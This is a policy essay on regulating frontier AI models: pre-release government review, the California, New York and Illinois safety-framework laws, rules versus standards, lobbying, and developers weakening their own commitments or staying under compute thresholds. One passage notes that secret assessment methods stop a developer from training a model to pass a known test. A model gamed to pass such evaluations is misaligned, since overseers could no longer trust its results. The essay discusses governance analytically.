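In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a process that lets developers give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the process gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finished the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they had still not published it in September, and CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* reports that many of its standards will be classified.

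Although the reviewer has no formal power to say no, the government stopped one developer by using a different law. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days during the summer. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before wider access. The export control order worked as a standard with almost no guidance and an immediate penalty. Anthropic couldn't have looked up in advance what would lead to such an order, and at the assumed $10 million a day, the 19 days would cost $190 million.

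De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish what triggers it and how long it can last. She points out that export controls on encryption worked this way for decades. Officials published the key lengths that brought a product under the controls but kept their assessment methods secret. For frontier models, this would make the trigger a rule and leave the assessment as a standard. Keeping the assessment methods secret also helps because a developer can't train a model to pass a test the developer has never seen.

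The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September added no power to refuse a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises, including internal controls and outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require approval before release either. The developer of a model above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. China comes closer to licensing, because companies must register many generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, though the checks deal largely with the content the services produce.

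The companies disagree about how much power a reviewer should have. Amodei has proposed letting a regulator block a model. OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September but said they were not meant as a system of licensing, compulsory testing before release or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). By 1 December its position had shifted somewhat, with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that developers should have to prove their safeguards are good enough each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They left open what part governments would play and who would enforce this duty, which has little force until somebody has the power to reject a developer's proof.

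### When the first approval becomes the rule

Reviewers also need thresholds to measure a model against, and OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code, as InfoCom reports. Even a perfect measure of perplexity could only show when a model needs a review, not whether the monitoring works.

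If a regulator has no agreed criteria, its first few approvals will tend to become the criteria. Suppose it had approved Astra, which refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's test. The next developer to reach 92 per cent would expect approval too, even if its model were far better at hacking. The regulator could explain why the cases differ, but each distinction makes its next decision harder to predict, and developers will pay lawyers to argue about these distinctions.

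Precedent also makes review cheaper, so reviewers will be tempted to rely on it. Twenty separate reviews at $3 million each would have cost $60 million. If the first three cost $3 million each and the other 17 cost $500,000 each because the main questions are settled, the total is $17.5 million, which is less than the $20 million the rule would have cost, leaving delay aside. But reviewers have the least experience in the first case, and if they settle a question wrongly then, they may repeat the mistake in the other 19. An approval that expires after a year, or that states which facts it depended on, would limit the damage, though someone would then have to pay for a new review.

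Courts may limit how long a reviewer can decide cases without fixed rules. Diver mentions a state judge who barred a liquor licensing board from rejecting more applicants until it wrote rules explaining its vague "public interest" test. A developer whose model was refused could ask a court for a similar order. If the court agreed, the regulator would have to write its rules after seeing only a handful of models. It might list factors such as alignment, containment and monitoring, but Diver found that such lists help very little without a stated weight for each factor. A developer with good monitoring and doubtful alignment still wouldn't know whether its model would pass.

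## Who writes the law, who applies it, and how each can be swayed

Legislatures and reviewers learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Kaplow assumes that the lawmaker and the court both want the right answer and would both find it, so his comparison leaves out the danger that these companies will sway them. If developers can influence the lawmaker more easily than the court, or the reverse, the choice between a rule and a standard affects what the law requires as well as what it costs.

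### Laws that developers complete themselves

Three American states have passed laws that leave most of the content for developers to write. California's SB 53 came first and took effect in January 2026. Its central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Lawmakers left developers to choose the thresholds at which they will treat a model's capabilities as a possible cause of catastrophe, and did not specify which precautions are enough.

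New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's ten subjects almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first of the three laws to require an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

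As with the EU's code of practice, much of the promulgation cost falls on the developers. If a framework costs $3 million to write and seven developers each write their own, together they spend $21 million, while the states spend very little. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the attorney general sue a developer for up to $1 million each time it fails to comply with its own framework. This duty is cheap to enforce because the court only has to compare what the company did with what it promised, and nobody has to prove that a model was unsafe.

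This gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise to stop training if a model scores above 70 per cent on some test is much easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate measures". But the penalty may be too small to affect how developers word their promises or whether they keep them. If a day's delay costs a developer $10 million, as in the earlier examples, a 30-day pause costs $300 million. Breaking a promise to pause would cost at most $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million in Illinois, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A developer that keeps its promise will mostly do so to protect its reputation, or because it thinks the promise was right.

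The audits should make developers' broken promises easier to discover. Under the Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written a framework and followed it, so a developer could pass by following a weak one.

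Auditors will also have very few clients. If four firms share seven audits a year, losing one client would cost a firm more than half of the average firm's income from this work, so each firm has a reason not to offend any client. The profession barely exists yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California's legislature considered audits starting in 2030 but removed them before passing SB 53, as the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows.

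### One text in three states

Eric Posner observed that legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws, and these three laws fit that pattern. California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul approved a text closer to California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois lawmakers modelled their bill on the other two while industry lobbyists urged them towards a de facto national standard. Rewind 93.5 reports that later amendments to the audit requirement addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

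Copying saved New York and Illinois most of the cost of working out their own text, and it saves developers money because they can use much the same framework in all three states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks are sufficient. They may well be, since New York's legislators noted in the Act that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily.

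Legislators also learn less from three copies of a law than from three different laws. Suppose three legislatures, working independently, each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a good approach. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 94 per cent, and the others can learn from it. If two of them copy the first, the chance stays at 60 per cent. Copying also makes the first legislature a better target for lobbyists, because a clause they get removed there may never appear elsewhere. Illinois, however, adopted annual audits after California had dropped them.

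### Principles first, or rules now

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulation should start with broad duties, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure". It also recommends that regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers carry out these duties, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. As safety practices mature, the law should probably add more rules, though some requirements could be rules from the start, and the right amount of detail can vary by requirement.

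Schuett and colleagues' recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that anyone who disputes these might prefer more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their interests differ from the public's. Regulators lack expertise and information, though they can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed instructions for it. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

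The test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in supports several of these assumptions. But the proposal relies heavily on close oversight because developers' interests differ from the public's, and the states have enacted much less oversight than that. In California, no official has to approve a framework, and none can reject one for being too weak. The audits in Illinois help somewhat, but they don't change who decides what is adequate.

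Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set binding requirements now. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, though it gives no details of these cases there. ARI concludes that companies which might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. It argues that the government should have the final authority to set requirements and punish breaches, and that developers should have to test models and add adequate safeguards before release.

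ARI calls its approach rules-based, but its requirement of "adequate safeguards" is a standard. Much of what it wants concerns who decides, and an agency that judged each model under a broad test could satisfy most of its conditions. Schuett and colleagues also want close supervision. The two sides are therefore closer than their labels, and they disagree mainly about whether developers should supply the law's content while regulators are still learning.

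The case for waiting also depends on lawmakers returning to write the rule. Suppose a law will last five years and govern 20 frontier decisions a year. Compared with a broad principle, a good rule reduces expected harm by $100 million per decision, and a bad rule increases it by the same amount. A rule written now has a 60 per cent chance of being good, so on average it is worth $20 million per decision, or $2 billion in all. If lawmakers first spend two years learning from what developers do, their rule might have an 80 per cent chance of being good. It would be worth an average of $60 million for each of the remaining 60 decisions, or $3.6 billion.

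In this example, waiting is better only if the chance that lawmakers eventually write the rule is at least 56 per cent. Writing a rule now and replacing it after two years would be better still, and would be worth $4.4 billion before drafting costs if lawmakers learned just as much in the meantime. The strongest reason to begin with principles is therefore that rules are hard to replace, and lawmakers can make them easier to replace. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives a state department less power. The department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but it can't make developers adopt stronger safeguards.

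### How a large firm can shape a later requirement

A developer that expects principles to turn into rules has a reason to consider what the regulator will learn from its present conduct. It is in the same position as the single large bank in the model by Kotowski and colleagues, which held too little capital because it knew the regulator wouldn't order an expensive change later.

A developer could do something similar by releasing a model early. Once thousands of businesses depend on the model, withdrawing it hurts them as well as the developer, and a regulator who weighs costs against benefits will hesitate to order it. If regulators are likely to turn common practice into rules, a developer also has a reason to promise little in its framework. A developer that finds some precaution unusually cheap may instead promise a lot, hoping that the eventual rule will burden its rivals.

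Kotowski and colleagues find that even with one large firm, a standard can do better than a rule when changing course later costs a moderate amount. Suppose high capital brings a public benefit of $75 million and is equally likely to cost the bank $10 million or $100 million. A later change in either direction costs $20 million. The best rule requires high capital and yields an average net benefit of $20 million.

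Under a standard, a bank that starts with low capital makes the regulator suspect that its costs are low. If they are, forcing the bank to raise its capital is still worth $45 million to society, so the regulator's threat to do so is believable and the bank starts with high capital whatever its costs. The regulator can then set a lax requirement. A bank with high costs pays $20 million to reduce its capital and saves $100 million, while a bank with low costs would save only $10 million and so keeps its capital high. The average net benefit is $22.5 million, slightly better than under the rule. The advantage disappears if changing capital later costs more than $25 million.

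OpenAI's plan to open Astra's hacking abilities first to a small group and later to more people resembles the bank that starts high. A regulator could encourage this by treating a cautious start as normal and letting developers relax it if they show good reason. This approach would work less well for model weights, because a developer can't take them back after publishing them.

Kotowski and colleagues also suggest combining the two forms. A rule would exclude the laxest option before anyone acts, and a regulator would later choose among the remaining options. For instance, a legislature could forbid testing an AI model's hacking ability on computers with an open internet connection, and let the regulator decide how much further isolation the model needs. Developers could then influence only the regulator's decision. But their economic model assumes that the regulator knows the public benefit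 of each precaution, which they admit may be a formidable requirement even in bank regulation. In frontier AI, much of the disagreement is about how large that benefit is.

### What firms tell lawmakers

Firms can influence a rule by what they say before it is fixed, but not by what they do afterward. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, model a lawmaker who doesn't know the costs or benefits of care and believes what people say about them. They compare one general rule covering many activities with a specific rule for each, which is a separate question from the choice between rules and standards.

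In the model, n people each carry on one activity. One unit of care in activity i costs the person who does it cᵢ and brings a total benefit of 1, shared equally among all n people. More care is worthwhile whenever cᵢ is less than 1. But the person taking care receives only 1/n of the benefit, so they would like less care in their own activity whenever cᵢ is more than 1/n.

If every activity has its own rule, each person lobbies about that rule and leaves the others alone, because lobbying has a fixed cost and they have little to gain from anyone else's care. Measured from a starting level of zero, the required care becomes

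xᵢ = −(cᵢ − 1/n).

The lawmaker therefore lowers the requirement for every activity, even those where more care would be worth its cost. With one rule for everybody, a person who asks for less care in their own activity also gets less protection from everyone else's. So they will want a laxer rule only if cᵢ is greater than 1, when less care would also be better for society.

The disadvantage of a general rule is that it ignores differences between activities. With c̄ as the average cost and a large number of activities, the gain per activity from using one rule instead of many approaches

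c̄(1 − c̄) − Var(c).

If every activity has a cost of 0.5, the general rule is better by 0.25. If half have a cost of 0.2 and half a cost of 1.4, the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.36, so specific rules are better by 0.2. Mahoney and Sanchirico also find that people spend less on lobbying under a general rule, which is another advantage.

The state laws go further than the specific rules in this model, because each developer writes its own rules instead of trying to persuade a lawmaker. A single rule for all frontier developers would help less than the model suggests, because the model assumes that the people who lobby also receive all the benefits of care. Suppose seven developers each spend 50 cents on one unit of care, and together this brings society $7, of which each developer receives only 5 cents. Each still loses 45 cents, so all seven will lobby together for a lax rule. To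 change their minds, the rule would have to cover many other industries whose accidents could hurt them.

Negligence law is general enough, but it is a standard, and Mahoney and Sanchirico acknowledge that people would spend money persuading judges instead of lawmakers. A sceptical lawmaker could also discount what firms say, although one who enjoys lobbyists' attention may not want to. The changes in New York and Illinois show that lawmakers listened to the industry, but not whether it misled them. Some of its objections may have been right.

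### A line that its author can move

Pressure can also change decisions inside a company. The usual argument for a fixed limit is that people who judge each case separately tend to compare it with the last one they approved. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 per cent risk of serious harm, and each later model is a fifth riskier than the one before. Each increase looks small, particularly if a rival is about to release something similar, but after ten of them the risk is 6.2 per cent. A limit of 2 per cent would have stopped the developer at the fourth increase. The limit may also be easier to agree on if the company sets it years earlier, when nobody knows whose project it will stop.

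The loss of the space shuttle Challenger supports this argument but also shows a weakness in it, because managers under pressure to launch were free to drop a clear temperature limit. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the damage because every crew returned safely. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. A seal failed in the cold the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

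Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, raises the same problem. In May 2025 the policy led the company to take the costly step of adding stronger protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, even though it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security commitment so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems handling the weights.

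The promise to pause training was harder to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it in the February 2026 rewrite because it was unwilling to stop while rivals carried on. A fixed rule was supposed to withstand that kind of competition. There is a respectable argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. But that was also true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, so the episode supports the view that a developer keeps its own rule only until doing so becomes hard.

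California's law was already in force and did not prevent the rewrite. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with that law and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even to change the framework that the law covers, a developer doesn't need anyone's permission. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can't mislead the public about its compliance in the meantime.

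OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has moved in a similar direction. In April 2025 the company added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had really changed before relaxing any requirements, and to announce publicly that it was doing so. This is more honest than an absolute promise that nobody expects the company to keep, but it lets the most careless developer affect how careful OpenAI has to be.

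The framework required a halt at the "critical" level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to revise this commitment somehow once Astra approached that level, because it had never worked out which safeguards would be adequate. The commitment set a rule for when to stop and a standard for when to resume, and OpenAI applied the standard itself. The company restricted work on Astra just weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so it's hard to know how much of its caution came from the framework.

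Both companies have kept some commitments that cost them money, so their frameworks have some value. A developer will keep a commitment as long as doing so costs less than the damage to its reputation from weakening it. If that damage would cost $200 million and each day of delay costs $10 million, the developer will delay a release for up to 20 days, but not for six months. Developers will therefore tend to weaken their commitments when the danger is hardest to fix, because the delay would be longest.

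A rule set by someone other than the party it binds can last much longer. The FAA's age limit for pilots stayed at 60 for 48 years despite the union's objections. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a firm rule on AI, but it also shows how long a doubtful rule can survive. A legislature could take a middle course by letting developers write their own frameworks but requiring 90 days' notice before they weaken one. They could still tighten a framework at once. If delay costs a developer $10 million a day, the notice period would cost it $900 million, so it would gain little by weakening its framework to release a model that was already finished.

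Officials can also be pressured, and ARI wants clear procedures for restricting a model so that penalties don't depend on political whims. An official applying a broad standard can favour one company without admitting it, while a published pass mark makes unequal treatment easier to see. But with so few developers, lawmakers can write a rule that hits only one of them, for example by setting a revenue threshold just below that company's revenue and above everyone else's.

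### Staying just under the limit

Developers can also use a published limit to avoid the law. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut it by about 5 per cent and avoid having to write a framework. If a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of the computation, the smaller run raises the error rate by only about a quarter of one per cent. A developer planning 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to cut its computation by 80 per cent, which would raise its error rate by about 8 per cent. That could leave it well behind its rivals, so it is more likely to accept the law's duties.

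This kind of avoidance is less serious than it looks. A model just below the limit is nearly as capable as one just above it, but lawmakers knew when they chose the number that any limit would exempt some models like that. Avoidance does more damage when a developer can keep all of a model's capability and still escape the law. New York and Illinois prevent one form of this by counting the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is therefore over the limit. Both states also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so moving the work to a small subsidiary doesn't help.

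Because the revenue limit applies to the previous year, a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without having to write a framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model. Outsiders would also struggle to spot a training run cut to stay within the compute limit, since developers often keep their compute figures secret.

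The model behind Kotowski and colleagues' "immune" rules leaves this problem out, because every firm in it complies and none can arrange its affairs to avoid a rule. Taxpayers can. If a simple rule taxes a rare transaction too lightly, advisers notice and sell it to their clients, and it soon stops being rare. The same could happen with AI. A legislature might reasonably ignore an unusual way of training models because only one developer uses it, but exempting it gives other developers a reason to adopt it. The law therefore partly determines how often a kind of case arises, although Kaplow's model treats that frequency, n, as fixed.

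Lawmakers can back up a rule with a standard that applies only to avoidance. For example, they could keep the 10²⁶ limit and also cover any developer that designs a training run mainly to stay below it. Most developers could still rely on the number. A developer that planned a run just under the limit for ordinary budget reasons would need a lawyer and records of why it chose that size.
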